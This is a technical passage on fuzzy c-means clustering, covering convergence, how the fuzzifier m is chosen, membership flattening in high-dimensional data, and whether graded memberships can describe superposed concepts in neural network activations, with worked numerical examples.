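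K-means has to put the item at 5 in one cluster. If it breaks the tie toward the first, the prototypes move to 2, the average of 0, 1 and 5, and to 9.5. If it breaks the tie the other way, they move to 0.5 and 8. Both results are stable and have a total squared distance of 14.5, so the tie-breaking rule alone determines which of two quite different descriptions k-means produces. Fuzzy c-means avoids this arbitrary choice and keeps its prototypes close to the two tight pairs.

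If the memberships were not squared, the item at 5 would have a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.25, and the first prototype would move to about 1.45.

The 0.5 remains ambiguous, since the item at 5 could be a mixture of the two groups or the only example of a third.

### Stopping and convergence

According to Babuska's textbook chapter *Fuzzy Clustering*, the algorithm usually stops when memberships change by less than 0.001 between iterations, but a tolerance of 0.01 works well in most cases and is much faster. The algorithm can instead stop when the prototypes settle, which requires storing far fewer numbers. Cannon and colleagues warn that the two rules may lead to different solutions.

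Neither update can increase J, but this does not guarantee that the algorithm finds the best solution. In 1980 Bezdek published an incorrect proof that the algorithm leads to a local minimum, a solution that no small change can improve. *Convergence theory for fuzzy c-means* (Bezdek, Hathaway and colleagues, 1987) gave a counterexample and a weaker result, that every run converges, at least along a subsequence, to either a local minimum or a saddle point, where the slope is zero but the objective still falls in some directions. The paper also cautioned against repeating the original claim, but Babuska's chapter still says the algorithm leads to a local minimum.

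The five-item example has such a point. If both prototypes start at 5, each item is equally far from both, and the update leaves the prototypes where they are. J is then 41, compared with about 10 for the solution above. A slightly different start would escape from this point, but other poor solutions are stable. Blömer, Brauer and Bujna (2015) proved in *Complexity and Approximation of the Fuzzy K-Means Problem* that the result can be arbitrarily worse than the best one, even when the starting prototypes are items from the data. The algorithm does converge to a given minimum if it starts close enough.

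Blömer and colleagues also showed that the optimal solution cannot always be written exactly using arithmetic and roots. For example, with two clusters and m = 2, neither the optimal prototypes nor the optimal memberships for the six points −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3 can be written this way. K-means, however, can be solved exactly and efficiently when the points lie on a line. In practice, analysts run fuzzy c-means from several starting points and keep the result with the lowest J.

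Graded memberships can make good prototypes easier to find. Klawonn generated three round clusters, two on the left and one on the right, and ran the hard version of the algorithm from random starts. In almost 30% of runs, one prototype covered both left-hand clusters while the other two split the right-hand one. Hard assignment cannot correct this, because the left-hand items have no effect on the two distant prototypes. Fuzzy c-means with m = 2 found the correct arrangement every time, since every item has some effect on every prototype.

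In a second example, Klawonn placed 50 points around 0, 50 around 5 and 10 stray points around 10, and looked for the two main groups. The hard objective had four bad minima in which a prototype settled on the stray points. Two of these minima disappeared at m = 2, and all four at m = 3.

Fuzzy c-means can still get stuck in a poor solution. *Fuzzy e-Means* (Tiwari and Rathore, 2026) compared the standard algorithm, started from random items, with a version that begins with one pass of hard clustering. On a forest-cover dataset with 100 clusters, the hard start reached a fuzzy objective 3.9% lower than the standard algorithm did after 300 iterations. On the same data with seven clusters, the hard start led to a worse solution in two of five runs.

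The parameter m therefore affects both how well the algorithm searches and how graded its final memberships are. A value that helps the search may not describe the overlap between clusters well. The search and the final memberships can be handled separately, and Klawonn recommends starting a modified algorithm from the result of an ordinary fuzzy c-means run.

### Ratios of distances

For any two clusters, dividing one membership by the other cancels the shared denominator:

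u₁ / u₂ = (d₂² / d₁²)^(1/(m−1))

Multiplying all of an item's distances to the cluster centers by the same number leaves its memberships unchanged. An item at squared distances of 1 and 4 gets the same memberships as one at 100 and 400. This is why the photograph of a cat on a car and the blurred photograph could both get memberships of 0.5 in each cluster.

The parameter m determines how strongly a given ratio of distances affects the memberships. For an item at squared distances of 1 and 4, the results are:

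| m | Membership in the nearer cluster | Membership in the farther cluster | Contribution to J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | above 0.999 | below 0.001 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.12 |

The item and the prototypes are the same in every row. At m = 1.1 the item belongs almost entirely to one cluster, and at m = 5 it looks nearly evenly shared.

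The last column shows why m cannot be chosen by minimizing J. A partial membership raised to a higher power is smaller, so J falls as m increases, whatever the data. Minimizing J over m as well would push m upward without limit. Blömer and colleagues define the problem with m chosen in advance rather than optimized.

As m approaches 1, the exponent 1/(m−1) grows without limit. Each point then belongs entirely to its nearest cluster, even if another is only slightly farther away, and the method becomes k-means. As m goes to infinity, the exponent goes to zero, so every membership approaches 1/c regardless of distance, and every prototype approaches the average of the whole dataset.

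If the prototypes stay fixed, changing m never changes the order of an item's memberships. The nearest prototype always has the largest membership, so assigning each item to the cluster with its largest membership gives the same partition for every m. An item exactly halfway between two prototypes has memberships of 0.5 and 0.5 at every m above 1, but m changes how far from the halfway point an item can be and still look shared.

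One can measure this by counting the items that do not clearly belong to one cluster. *Robust fuzzy clustering with cellwise outliers* (Zaccaria, Benzakour and colleagues, 2025) calls an assignment weak if the item's largest membership is below 0.90. Suppose items are spread evenly along the line between prototypes at 1 and 9. With m = 2, every item between 3 and 7 is weakly assigned, which is 50% of them. The share is about 5% with m = 1.1, 27% with m = 1.5, and 80% with m = 3. By changing only m, an analyst could therefore report that 5% or 80% of the same items are shared between two concepts.

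The number of clusters also affects memberships, because each item's total membership is divided among all the prototypes. If an item is at a squared distance of 1 from its nearest prototype and 4 from one other, its largest membership at m = 2 is 0.80. With nine others at a squared distance of 4, it drops to 0.31. A low largest membership may therefore reflect many clusters rather than a strong connection to any second one.

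### Memberships that never reach zero

The formula gives an item some membership in every cluster, however distant the prototype, unless the item sits exactly on another prototype. Klawonn and Höppner, in *An Alternative Approach to the Fuzzifier in Fuzzy Clustering*, regard this as a defect and trace it to the function uᵐ. Its slope at zero is zero, so a very small membership adds almost nothing to the objective function, even if the cluster is very far away. At the minimum, the objective function rises with membership at the same rate for every cluster, so every cluster gets some.

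These tiny memberships can add up. Suppose a small group has one item at −1 and one at 1, and a large group has 1,000 items at 9 and 1,000 at 11. The prototypes start at 0 and 10, the centres of the two groups. K-means would leave them there. With m = 2, each of the 2,000 items in the large group has a membership of only about 0.01 in the small group's cluster, but together they move its prototype from 0 to 0.95 in the first update, then to about 1.4 and 1.7 in the next two.

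Klawonn and Höppner show a case in which a dense cluster pulls in a second prototype, leaving a sparse cluster without one. They also point out that adding a distant cluster, along with a prototype to cover it, shifts all the existing prototypes, although one would expect a well-separated cluster to have no effect on the others.

This could matter for units with one common trigger and one rare one, such as Foote's neuron in which one behaviour outnumbered another by almost 50 to 1. The effect depends on the ratio and on the distance between the groups, and groups closer together would interfere more. With 50 items at 9 and 50 at 11, the first update in the example moves the small group's prototype only to about 0.05.

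Choosing a small m reduces the effect, but it also makes the memberships nearly hard, even for items that really are ambiguous. Klawonn and Höppner instead replace uᵐ with another function t(u). It should still rise from 0 to 1 and become steeper as u increases, because otherwise the memberships would become hard again. But its slope at zero should be positive, so that even a little membership has a cost. They propose

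t(u) = (e^(αu) − 1) / (e^α − 1)

where the analyst chooses α > 0. A cluster then gets a membership of exactly zero if its squared distance is more than e^α times that of the nearest cluster. With α = 0.5, the cutoff is about 1.65 times. This setting also gave the right clusters in the case where the dense cluster had captured a second prototype.

Klawonn gives a quadratic alternative, αu² + (1 − α)u, with α between 0 and 1. The resulting objective mixes the fuzzy objective at m = 2 with the k-means objective. With α = 0.5, any cluster whose squared distance is more than three times that of the nearest cluster gets a membership of zero. An item at squared distances of 1 and 4 therefore belongs entirely to the nearer cluster. An item at squared distances of 1 and 2 gets memberships of 0.83 and 0.17, compared with 0.67 and 0.33 from ordinary fuzzy c-means at m = 2.

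A third option, also from Klawonn, is to build the function from straight segments. With three segments, the only possible memberships are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The analyst can then set the cutoff for zero and the amount of overlap almost independently, whereas α controls both.

Costa and Thompson (2026), in *Spectrally Tuned Bandwidth Selection for Kernel Fuzzy Relational Clustering*, treat a positive slope at zero as desirable in any such function, since it lets hard and graded memberships coexist. They propose 1 − (1 − u)^(1/m), which has a positive slope at zero but becomes infinitely steep as u approaches 1. With three or more clusters, this function can give an item zero membership in a distant cluster. But because of the steepness near 1, an item never belongs entirely to its nearest cluster unless it sits on the prototype. With two clusters, the function therefore produces no zeros for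 items between the prototypes. At m = 2, squared distances of 1 and 4 give memberships of 0.94 and 0.06, the same as the ordinary function gives at m = 1.5.

Exact zeros would help describe a polysemantic unit, because they could separate the few concepts relevant to an input from the many that are not. But none of these functions distinguishes the cat on the car from the blurred photograph, because the memberships still sum to one and depend only on ratios of distances. Doubling all of an item's squared distances doubles its contribution to the objective under any t(u), so the same memberships minimize it.

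### Choosing m

The usual choice is m = 2, and the most commonly cited range is 1.5 to 2.5. In *Fuzzifier Selection in Fuzzy C-Means from Cluster Size Distribution Perspective*, Zhou and Yang (2019) trace both to a 1995 paper by Pal and Bezdek, who used a heuristic criterion to find the range and suggested its midpoint when nothing else constrains the choice. Bezdek had also argued for m = 2 in 1976, based on a physical interpretation of the algorithm. In 1986, Cannon and colleagues wrote that there was no theoretical basis for choosing a good value, and that people typically reported 1.1 to 5 as the useful range.

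Later recommendations for m vary widely. Zhou and Yang list several, including 1.25 to 1.75, from work on word recognition; 1.4 to 2.6, from an analysis of uncertainty; and 1.5 to 4, from an analysis of robustness. Another study in their list concluded that the results are not sensitive to m. For an item at squared distances of 1 and 4 from two cluster centers, raising m from 1.25 to 4 lowers its membership in the nearer cluster from above 0.99 to 0.61. Costa and Thompson say that most of the guidelines rely heavily on heuristic arguments, though theory does set upper bounds on m for some data. *A simple and fast method to determine the parameters for fuzzy c-means* (2010) argues that m = 2 should not be the default because the right value depends on the structure of the dataset.

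Cluster sizes are one part of that structure. Zhou and Yang tested ten values of m from 1.2 to 3 on 12 datasets with known groups, most of them very unequal in size. They measured the variation in cluster sizes before and after clustering and preferred the m that changed it least. The lowest value, 1.2, was best by this measure on most of the datasets, and m = 2 was best on none.

One of their artificial datasets has two groups, of 100 and 900 items. The reported variation in cluster sizes implies that the smaller cluster had about 113 items at m = 1.2, 146 at m = 2 and 295 at m = 3. In another dataset, with five groups, the variation stayed close to its true value up to m = 1.8, then fell by 40% at m = 2. This fits Klawonn and Höppner's account, in which large groups pull in the prototypes of small ones.

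Zhou and Yang's criterion for choosing m requires the true group sizes, which an analyst exploring a polysemantic unit does not know. They also concede that preserving the sizes doesn't guarantee a better partition, since a cluster can have the right number of items but the wrong ones. On one three-dimensional dataset, none of the ten values of m came close to reproducing the true variation in group size.

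Some analysts choose m for the spread of memberships it produces. In *EMU/GAMA* (2026), a study of methods for identifying galaxies with active nuclei, astronomers found that values of m above 2 squeezed the memberships into a range from 0.3 to 0.7. They chose 1.4 because they wanted to use the full range from 0 to 1, not because of evidence about how many galaxies are truly intermediate. They noted that the memberships are not probabilities and that the choice of m affects the probabilities they calculate later.

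The analyst sets m and so partly chooses how much overlap fuzzy c-means reports. Zaccaria and colleagues count this as an advantage, because m can be set "depending on the purpose of the analysis". In their example, a clinic uses graded memberships to select patients with ambiguous symptoms for further tests, and can adjust m until the number of patients suits its priorities. A mixture model, which assigns each item a probability of having come from each component (the item's responsibilities), has no comparable control.

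The clinic has a practical reason to want a certain number of borderline cases, but someone describing a neuron wants to know how many of its inputs really combine concepts. If that number depends mainly on m, we learn little about the neuron from it.

Matching m to a known amount of overlap can make the choice less arbitrary. In a simulation, Zaccaria and colleagues could calculate from how the data were generated that 5% of items in one setting and 7% in another should be weakly assigned. They used m = 1.35 for ordinary fuzzy c-means in both settings, which gave 10% and 4%, too much overlap in the first and too little in the second.

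Tiwari and Rathore did this on a larger scale. They used data with known memberships and chose the m whose average largest membership was closest to the true average. The best values were 1.3 to 1.5 for artificial clusters in three dimensions. For a simulated brain scan, in which the fraction of each tissue in each small volume is known, they were 1.8 with three tissues and 1.6 with nine.

The usual m = 2 could be far off. On a three-dimensional dataset with 256 clusters, the true average of the largest membership was 0.85, but fuzzy c-means gave 0.78 at m = 1.5 and only 0.28 at m = 2. With 16 clusters and the same true average, it gave 0.83 and 0.53. For the three brain tissues, where the true average was 0.91, it gave 0.95 and 0.86. Tiwari and Rathore conclude that m = 2 comes close to the right value only for low-dimensional data with few clusters, whereas the activation vectors of a language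 model have hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

Fuzzy c-means also suits the brain scan unusually well, because the fractions of different tissues in a small volume sum to one, while the coefficients of concepts in an activation vector need not. And in a trained network, an analyst cannot set m beforehand from the true degree of overlap, because the clustering is supposed to reveal it.

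## Why memberships flatten in high-dimensional activations

The vectors that pass between layers in the smallest GPT-2 have 768 dimensions. With m = 2, fuzzy c-means tends to give items in a space of that size almost the same membership in every cluster, and its prototypes then converge on the mean of all the data. This can happen even when the groups are far apart, so flat memberships in a layer's activations are not evidence that its inputs combine concepts.

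### Distance concentration

As the number of dimensions grows, the distance from an item to its nearest neighbour often approaches the distance to its farthest one, an effect called distance concentration. In *The Effect of Noise and Outliers on Fuzzy Clustering of High Dimensional Data*, Himmelspach and Conrad (2016) attribute the failure of fuzzy c-means on such data to this effect. A squared distance is a sum over all the dimensions. If only a few dimensions separate the groups, the rest add about the same amount to every squared distance. The differences between squared distances remain, but the ratios between them approach one. Fuzzy c-means memberships depend only on these ratios, so they become nearly equal across clusters.

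Suppose two equally large groups have centres 10 apart, and items scatter around their group's centre with a standard deviation of 1 in every dimension. The groups are easy to tell apart, because the boundary halfway between the centres is five standard deviations from each, so fewer than one item in a million falls on the wrong side. In 768 dimensions, an item's squared distance to its own centre is about 768, or 1 for each dimension, and its squared distance to the other centre is about 868, because the separation adds 10². The table gives a typical item's membership in its own cluster when the prototypes sit at the true centres.

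| Dimensions | Typical squared distances | Membership at m = 2 | Membership at m = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 and 102 | 0.98 | above 0.99 |
| 20 | 20 and 120 | 0.86 | above 0.99 |
| 100 | 100 and 200 | 0.67 | above 0.99 |
| 768 | 768 and 868 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| 3,072 | 3,072 and 3,172 | 0.51 | 0.58 |

K-means depends only on which distance is smaller, so it would still assign almost every item correctly from these prototypes. A mixture model with the right spread would also do well, because its responsibilities depend on the difference, which is 100 in every row.

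High dimension does not always have this effect. If the groups differed in every dimension, their separation would grow along with the noise, and the ratio would stay well away from one.

Tiwari and Rathore measured the effect by placing the same 256 artificial clusters in 3, 16 and 128 dimensions. The clusters' centres differed along three directions, and the rest of the space contained only noise, so the true overlap hardly changed. The value of the fuzzifier m that best matched this overlap fell from 1.4 to 1.1 and then to 1.02. In 128 dimensions, even m = 1.02 gave an average largest membership of 0.80, below the true value of 0.85.

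Word vectors give a similar result on real data. In *Analysis of Word Embeddings using Fuzzy Clustering*, Atakishiyev and Reformat (2019) clustered 437 English words using GloVe vectors, which are lists of numbers learned from the words that occur near each word. With m = 1.1, the number of these words whose largest membership was at most 0.75 rose from 25 with 50-dimensional vectors to 52 with 100-dimensional ones. Yet the clusters matched human judgments of similarity better. Of 93 pairs of words that people had rated as highly similar, an average of 42 shared a cluster in 50 dimensions and 48 in 100. At 200 dimensions, the algorithm no longer found the expected number of clusters.

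### From equal memberships to a single prototype

Near-equal memberships also pull the prototypes together. In the 768-dimensional example, suppose the prototypes start at the true centres, at −5 and 5 on the line that joins them. With m = 2, each item has a weight of 0.53², or 0.28, in its own cluster and 0.47², or 0.22, in the other. Each prototype is therefore an average of both clusters in nearly equal proportions, and the first update moves the prototypes to about −0.6 and 0.6. This makes the memberships even more equal, and the second update moves them to about −0.08 and 0.08. The prototypes keep approaching 0, the mean of all the data, where every item has memberships of exactly 0.5.

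In the example with five items on a line, placing both prototypes at the mean was also a solution, but a slightly different start was enough to escape it. In 768 dimensions, the prototypes move to the mean even when they start at the correct positions.

Winkler, Klawonn and Kruse found this collapse in artificial data designed to suit the algorithm (*Fuzzy c-means in high dimensional spaces*, 2011). With 100 clusters of 100 items each in 50 dimensions, the prototypes moved to the centre of the whole dataset almost regardless of where they started. The algorithm worked well in two dimensions with four clusters. Winkler et al. attribute the collapse to a local minimum of the objective function at the centre, so running the algorithm for longer would not help.

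Those two datasets differ in the number of clusters as well as the number of dimensions, and both matter. In an earlier paper, *Problems of Fuzzy c-Means Clustering and Similar Algorithms with High Dimensional Data Sets* (2010), Winkler and colleagues showed that having many prototypes affects the algorithm in much the same way as having many dimensions.

Tiwari and Rathore attribute the flattening to distant clusters, which together take up too much membership. A cluster's share falls with its distance r from the item as r^(−2/(m−1)), but if the centres fill a space of q dimensions, the number of clusters at distance r grows as r^(q−1). As more clusters are added farther out, their combined share stays bounded only if m is below 1 + 2/q, which is 1.67 for three dimensions and 1.04 for 50. With 4,096 clusters in three dimensions, the average largest membership was 0.75 at m = 1.5 and 0.14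 at m = 2.

### The upper bound on m

Whether the mean attracts the prototypes depends on m and on how the data are spread. Suppose all the prototypes sit close to the mean, displaced slightly along one direction, and let s be the share of the data's total variance that lies along that direction. If the items are all about equally far from the mean, each update multiplies the displacement by roughly

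2ms / (m − 1)

If this factor is below 1, the prototypes return to the mean. They return from every direction if the factor is below 1 even for the direction with the most variance, which requires

m > 1 / (1 − 2s)

where s is now the largest share. In the two-group example, the line between the centres holds about 3.3% of the variance. The factor at m = 2 is therefore 0.13, which is why the second update took the prototypes from 0.6 to 0.08. The bound is about 1.07, so the prototypes could stay apart at m = 1.05. If one direction holds half the variance or more, there is no bound.

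Yu, Cheng and Huang (2004), in *Analysis of the weighting exponent in the FCM*, showed how the stability of such solutions depends on the data. The form of their condition given above is from Tiwari and Rathore. Stability means only that prototypes near the mean will return to it, so other solutions may exist farther away. However, Wu (2012), in *Analysis of parameter selections for fuzzy c-means*, concludes that above the theoretical upper bound the mean is the only optimal solution.

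For data spread equally over 768 dimensions, s is 1/768 and the bound is 768/766, or about 1.003. Real activations are much less evenly spread, which raises the bound. Tiwari and Rathore calculated it for two sets of a million image embeddings, the vectors an image model produces to represent its inputs. The bound was 1.18 for CLIP, which has 512 dimensions, and 1.09 for DINOv3, which has 1,024. With equal spread, it would have been 1.004 for CLIP and 1.002 for DINOv3. The measured bounds imply that the strongest single direction holds about 8% of the variance in CLIP and 4% in DINOv3. Even with these higher bounds, m = 2 is far too high for either model.

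Even when m is below the bound, some prototypes can merge while others stay apart. With 1,024 clusters, the CLIP prototypes remained distinct at m = 1.05, but only 56% did at 1.1. The highest safe value that Tiwari and Rathore tried for DINOv3 was 1.03. Memberships can still be graded at such values. In the main benchmark, which included both sets of embeddings, the average largest membership ranged from 0.53 to 0.91 across datasets. However, Tiwari and Rathore suggest that embeddings need low values of m because of their number of dimensions, not because of how much the clusters overlap.

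One of their datasets had 118 dimensions but no upper bound on m, because a single direction held 58% of the variance. All 23 prototypes stayed distinct at m = 2. A layer with one dominant direction might also avoid full collapse, but this guarantees only that prototypes can separate along that direction. Concepts along weaker directions could still be lost.

### A formula for m and a reply from brain imaging

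In *A simple and fast method to determine the parameters for fuzzy c-means*, Schwämmle and Jensen look for the smallest m at which the algorithm finds no clusters in random data. They shuffled the values within each item, which destroys any real groups, and raised m until two prototypes coincided. This threshold hardly depended on the number of clusters, which agrees with the factor above, where that number does not appear. They then fitted a formula to the thresholds for N items in D dimensions:

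m = 1 + (1418/N + 22.05) D⁻² + (12.33/N + 0.243) D^(−0.0406 ln N − 0.1134)

For 1,000 items in 768 dimensions, the middle term is only 0.00004. The last term is 0.2553 × 768^(−0.394), or about 0.0187, so the formula gives m ≈ 1.019. With a million items it gives about 1.003, close to the theoretical bound for evenly spread data. The value for 1,000 items is probably higher because a small sample looks uneven by chance.

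Schwämmle and Jensen checked the formula on nine shuffled real datasets, and it came within 0.08 of the measured threshold each time. The measured thresholds ranged from 1.13 to 1.81, so 1.019 is well outside the range they checked.

At m = 1.019, an item whose squared distances to two prototypes differ by 5% gets memberships of about 0.93 and 0.07. A difference of 1% gives 0.63 and 0.37. Assignments are therefore nearly hard except for the items closest to the halfway point. This can be appropriate, because in 768 dimensions with equal noise in each, a 5% difference corresponds to centres about six standard deviations apart, and groups that far apart hardly overlap.

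Seghier (2018), in *Clustering of fMRI data*, grouped small volumes of the brain by how their activity changed over time, and considered the formula's values for the fuzzifier too low. The formula gave 1.044 for artificial data with 1,000 items and 100 time points, and 1.019 for a real scan with 227,716 items and 84 time points. Seghier used 1.5 for both, because earlier brain-imaging studies had obtained better results with values between 1.2 and 2.5.

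This is weaker evidence against the formula than it seems, because Schwämmle and Jensen used Euclidean distance, whereas Seghier used a correlation-based distance that greatly magnifies differences between high and low correlations. An item with a correlation of 0.9 with one prototype and 0.1 with another is about 20 times as far from the second as from the first, so at m = 1.5 it belongs almost entirely to the first cluster.

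Seghier's results also show signs that m was too high. In the real scan, some prototypes were identical once there were more than 13 clusters. In noisy artificial data with more than nine true groups, Seghier's method for choosing the number of clusters found too few when m was 2 or more. The results were still of some use despite the duplicate prototypes. For the real scan, the method selected 24 clusters, and one cluster's prototype followed the timing of the sounds played to the subject, with a correlation of 0.7.

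### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to reduce the number of dimensions before clustering. In the two-group example, projecting the items onto the line between the centres leaves typical squared distances of about 1 and 101, which give a membership of 0.99 at m = 2. Winkler and colleagues made the related point in 2010 that the number of dimensions can effectively be reduced when there are fewer prototypes than dimensions. Two prototypes differ only along one line, so the other 767 dimensions do not affect which is nearer.

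The analyst does not know the right line before clustering. The standard method, principal component analysis, keeps the directions with the most variance, which may not be the ones that matter. For the French and English sentences that might mention a dog, keeping one direction would preserve the language but lose whether the sentence mentions a dog. Under superposition, projecting onto fewer dimensions also makes the concept directions overlap more. For describing a single unit, contribution vectors such as those Dreyer and colleagues used are a better way to remove irrelevant content.

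Another option is to compare the angles between vectors and ignore their lengths. This helps somewhat in the two-group example if the origin lies halfway between the centres. Scaling the items and prototypes to length one changes the squared distances from 768 and 868 to about 1.64 and 2.36, and the memberships at m = 2 from 0.53 and 0.47 to 0.59 and 0.41. Prototypes of fixed length can't shrink to the mean, although they can all end up pointing the same way. Schwämmle and Jensen scaled each item to mean zero and standard deviation one, so that distances between items depended only on their correlations, but their threshold for m still fell towards 1 as the number of dimensions grew.

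*A Probabilistic ℓ1 Method for Clustering High Dimensional Data* (2015) instead adds up the absolute differences between coordinates, on the grounds that this distance is less sensitive to high dimension. The sum still includes noise from every coordinate. If the two groups differ in only one of the 768 coordinates, a typical item's distances to the two centres are about 613 and 622, a ratio of 1.02. If the difference is spread equally over all the coordinates, the ratio is 1.06. The ordinary distances also have a ratio of 1.06, so the change doesn't help in this example.

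Wu recommends giving each cluster a core, a central region whose items belong fully to that cluster. This can prevent the collapse, but it does so by making some assignments hard.

Himmelspach and Conrad tested two methods that treat dimensions separately. Attribute weighting gives each cluster its own weights, which are larger for the dimensions in which its items vary least. The multivariate version of fuzzy c-means computes a separate membership for each dimension, so distances never accumulate across dimensions. The data had 1,245 items in 20 dimensions, grouped into four clusters. In one layout, the same two dimensions separated all the clusters and the other 18 held values close to zero. In another, each cluster had its own pair of informative dimensions. Some runs added points that belonged to no cluster. All runs used m = 2.

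The table gives the error (the overall distance between the final prototypes and the true cluster means) and the spread (the sum of the distances between the prototypes). The correct spread, estimated from the most accurate runs, is about 31.6 in the first layout and 66 in the second.

| Data | Attribute weighting: error and spread | Per-dimension memberships: error and spread |
|---|---|---|
| Same two dimensions | 13.41 and 0.0004 | 0.019 and 31.58 |
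| Same two dimensions, with 300 stray points in all 20 dimensions | 95.24 and 90.86 | 12.81 and 38.16 |
| Different pairs of dimensions | 27.47 and 0.0017 | 0.072 and 65.97 |
| Different pairs, with 150 stray points spread among the pairs | 1.50 and 64.33 | 0.104 and 66.00 |
| Different pairs, with 300 stray points in all 20 dimensions | 36.42 and 127.20 | 12.42 and 73.79 |

Without stray points, attribute weighting collapsed in both layouts. It gave the most weight to the dimensions that were near zero for every cluster, because items vary least there. Adding 150 stray points to the second layout made every dimension vary, and the method then found roughly the right prototypes. Per-dimension memberships were accurate in all three cases, but not when the stray points had values in all 20 dimensions. A possibilistic version, which also reduces the influence of outliers, kept the error below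 1 in those cases.

Every run started from the true cluster means, so the results show whether a method stays near them, but not whether it can find them from an arbitrary start. The uninformative dimensions were also almost constant, whereas in a layer's activations they would vary with everything else in the input.

Per-dimension memberships also depend on the choice of coordinates, which is a drawback for activations. If the dimensions are neurons, each membership is based on a single neuron's activation, which under superposition may not show which concept is present. For example, the three Pythia neurons that respond to "social security" identify the phrase reliably only in combination.

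## Memberships compared with superposition on a small example

Memberships can misrepresent an activation vector even in two dimensions, where distance concentration is not a factor. This is easiest to see in invented examples, because we know the correct concept directions and coefficients.

### Two concepts at right angles

Suppose a layer with two dimensions represents cats along the direction (1, 0) and cars along (0, 1). A photograph with a cat at strength a and a car at strength b gives the activation vector (a, b). The table shows the memberships with one prototype at (1, 0), the other at (0, 1), and m = 2.

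| Activation vector | Content | Memberships (cat, car) | Hard assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | Cat | 1 and 0 | Cat |
| (1, 1) | Cat and car | 0.5 and 0.5 | Tie |
| (0, 0) | Neither | 0.5 and 0.5 | Tie |
| (0.5, 0.5) | Both at half strength | 0.5 and 0.5 | Tie |
| (1, 0.5) | Cat, with a car at half strength | 0.83 and 0.17 | Cat |
| (3, 0) | Cat at three times the strength | 0.71 and 0.29 | Cat |
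| (10, 0) | Cat at ten times the strength | 0.55 and 0.45 | Cat |

Three quite different photographs get memberships of 0.5 and 0.5, whatever the value of m. Two of them, (1, 1) and (0, 0), are each at distance 1 from both prototypes, so no rule that uses only these distances can tell a photograph with both concepts from one with neither, even if the rule doesn't require memberships to sum to one.

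A stronger cat gets a lower membership in the cat cluster. At (3, 0) the squared distances are 4 and 10, so the membership is 10/14, or 0.71. For a cat alone at strength t, it is

(t² + 1) / (2t² − 2t + 2)

This equals 1 when t = 1 and falls towards 0.5 as t grows, because a distant point is almost equally far from both prototypes. A smaller m delays the fall but leaves the limit at 0.5. With m = 1.1, the membership is above 0.999 at t = 3 and 0.90 at t = 10.

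These numbers make it hard to use memberships to detect mixtures. The photograph at (1, 0.5) contains a car and gets a cat membership of 0.83, while the one at (3, 0) contains no car and gets 0.71. Any threshold that marks the first as a mixture also marks the second.

Hard assignment labels (3, 0) and (10, 0) correctly. At (1, 0.5) it omits car, the weaker concept, and at (1, 1) a tie-breaking rule decides which concept to drop. At (0, 0) it assigns a concept although neither is present. Graded memberships are better at (1, 1) because they show that both clusters are equally close. The largest membership still gives the hard label, but the size of a membership does not measure the amount of a concept.

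A mixture model handles strength better than fuzzy c-means does. If both components are equally common and have a standard deviation of 1, the cat component's responsibility is 0.73 at (1, 0) and 0.95 at (3, 0). But it depends only on a − b, so it is 0.5 for all three tied photographs.

Another partial remedy is to add a third prototype at (0, 0) for photographs that contain neither concept. The empty photograph then belongs entirely to this cluster, while the cat on the car has memberships of 0.4 in cats, 0.4 in cars and 0.2 in neither. But the cat membership at (3, 0) drops further, to 0.54.

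### Three concepts in a plane

The example so far has no superposition, because there are as many dimensions as concepts. Adding dogs as a third concept and spreading the three directions 120 degrees apart produces the triangular arrangement described earlier. The table compares memberships with the simple additive readout used earlier, which sets negative projections to zero. The memberships are computed at m = 2, with a prototype at the tip of each direction.

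| Content | Memberships (cat, car, dog) | Hard assignment | Additive readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1, 0 and 0 | Cat | 1, 0 and 0 |
| Cat at strength 3 | 0.62, 0.19 and 0.19 | Cat | 3, 0 and 0 |
| Cat and car | 0.44, 0.44 and 0.11 | Tie between cat and car | 0.5, 0.5 and 0 |
| Cat at strength 2, car at strength 1 | 0.72, 0.18 and 0.10 | Cat | 1.5, 0 and 0 |
| All three | 0.33 each | Three-way tie | 0, 0 and 0 |
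| None | 0.33 each | Three-way tie | 0, 0 and 0 |

When a cat and a car are present, the activation vector points exactly away from the dog direction. The squared distances to the cat, car and dog prototypes are 1, 1 and 4, so the dog membership is still 0.11. As a unit vector turns from the cat direction to the direction midway between cat and car, its angle from the dog direction widens from 120 to 180 degrees, but its dog membership rises from 0 to 0.11. This happens because the vector is moving away from the cat prototype, where its cat membership was 1.

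The additive readout can also fail. With a cat at strength 2 and a car at strength 1, it gives the car a value of 0, the same as the dog, while the memberships rank the car above the dog. The projections also give that ranking before negative values are set to zero, with 1.5 for the cat, 0 for the car and −1.5 for the dog.

Sparse optimization, which searches for a small set of coefficients that reproduces the vector, recovers the coefficients exactly here. Shi and colleagues distinguish it from simple readouts like this one. In the triangle, adding the same amount to all three coefficients leaves the vector unchanged. Choosing the non-negative coefficients with the smallest total therefore gives 2, 1 and 0 for this photograph, and the right answer for any other with at most two of the concepts. The activation vector still contained the information that the memberships and the simple readout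 lost.

A photograph containing all three concepts has the same activation vector as an empty photograph, so the memberships do not cause the confusion between them. In the perpendicular example, the memberships did cause the confusion, because (1, 1) and (0, 0) were different vectors with the same memberships.

### Scaling vectors to length one

Dividing each activation vector by its length removes the effect of strength. In the perpendicular example, (3, 0) and (10, 0) both become (1, 0) and get a cat membership of 1. The vector (1, 0.5) becomes about (0.89, 0.45) and gets a membership of 0.84. After this step, a cat alone always has a higher cat membership than a cat with a car.

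Scaling discards the strength of each concept, as it does with DUNE's contribution vectors. Noise at (0.02, 0.01) gets the same memberships as a clear cat and a weaker car at (2, 1). A photograph that contains neither concept is at (0, 0), which has no direction and cannot be scaled, and tiny errors determine the memberships of any point close to it. An analyst could set aside short vectors before clustering, but would then need to choose a minimum length.

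One could also store each vector's length alongside its memberships. If the two directions are perpendicular and the coefficients are non-negative, the length and memberships determine both coefficients. The memberships then record the vector's angle indirectly, and it would be simpler to get the coefficients by projecting the vector onto the two directions.

Scaling to length 1 doesn't change the vector for the cat and the car in the triangle, because it already has that length. The dog's membership therefore stays at 0.11, even though the dog is absent.

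### Where fitted prototypes settle

These examples favour fuzzy c-means by placing the prototypes on the concept directions. In practice the algorithm has to find the prototypes. Suppose the four photographs (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) are equally common in the perpendicular example, and we run the algorithm with two clusters and m = 2.

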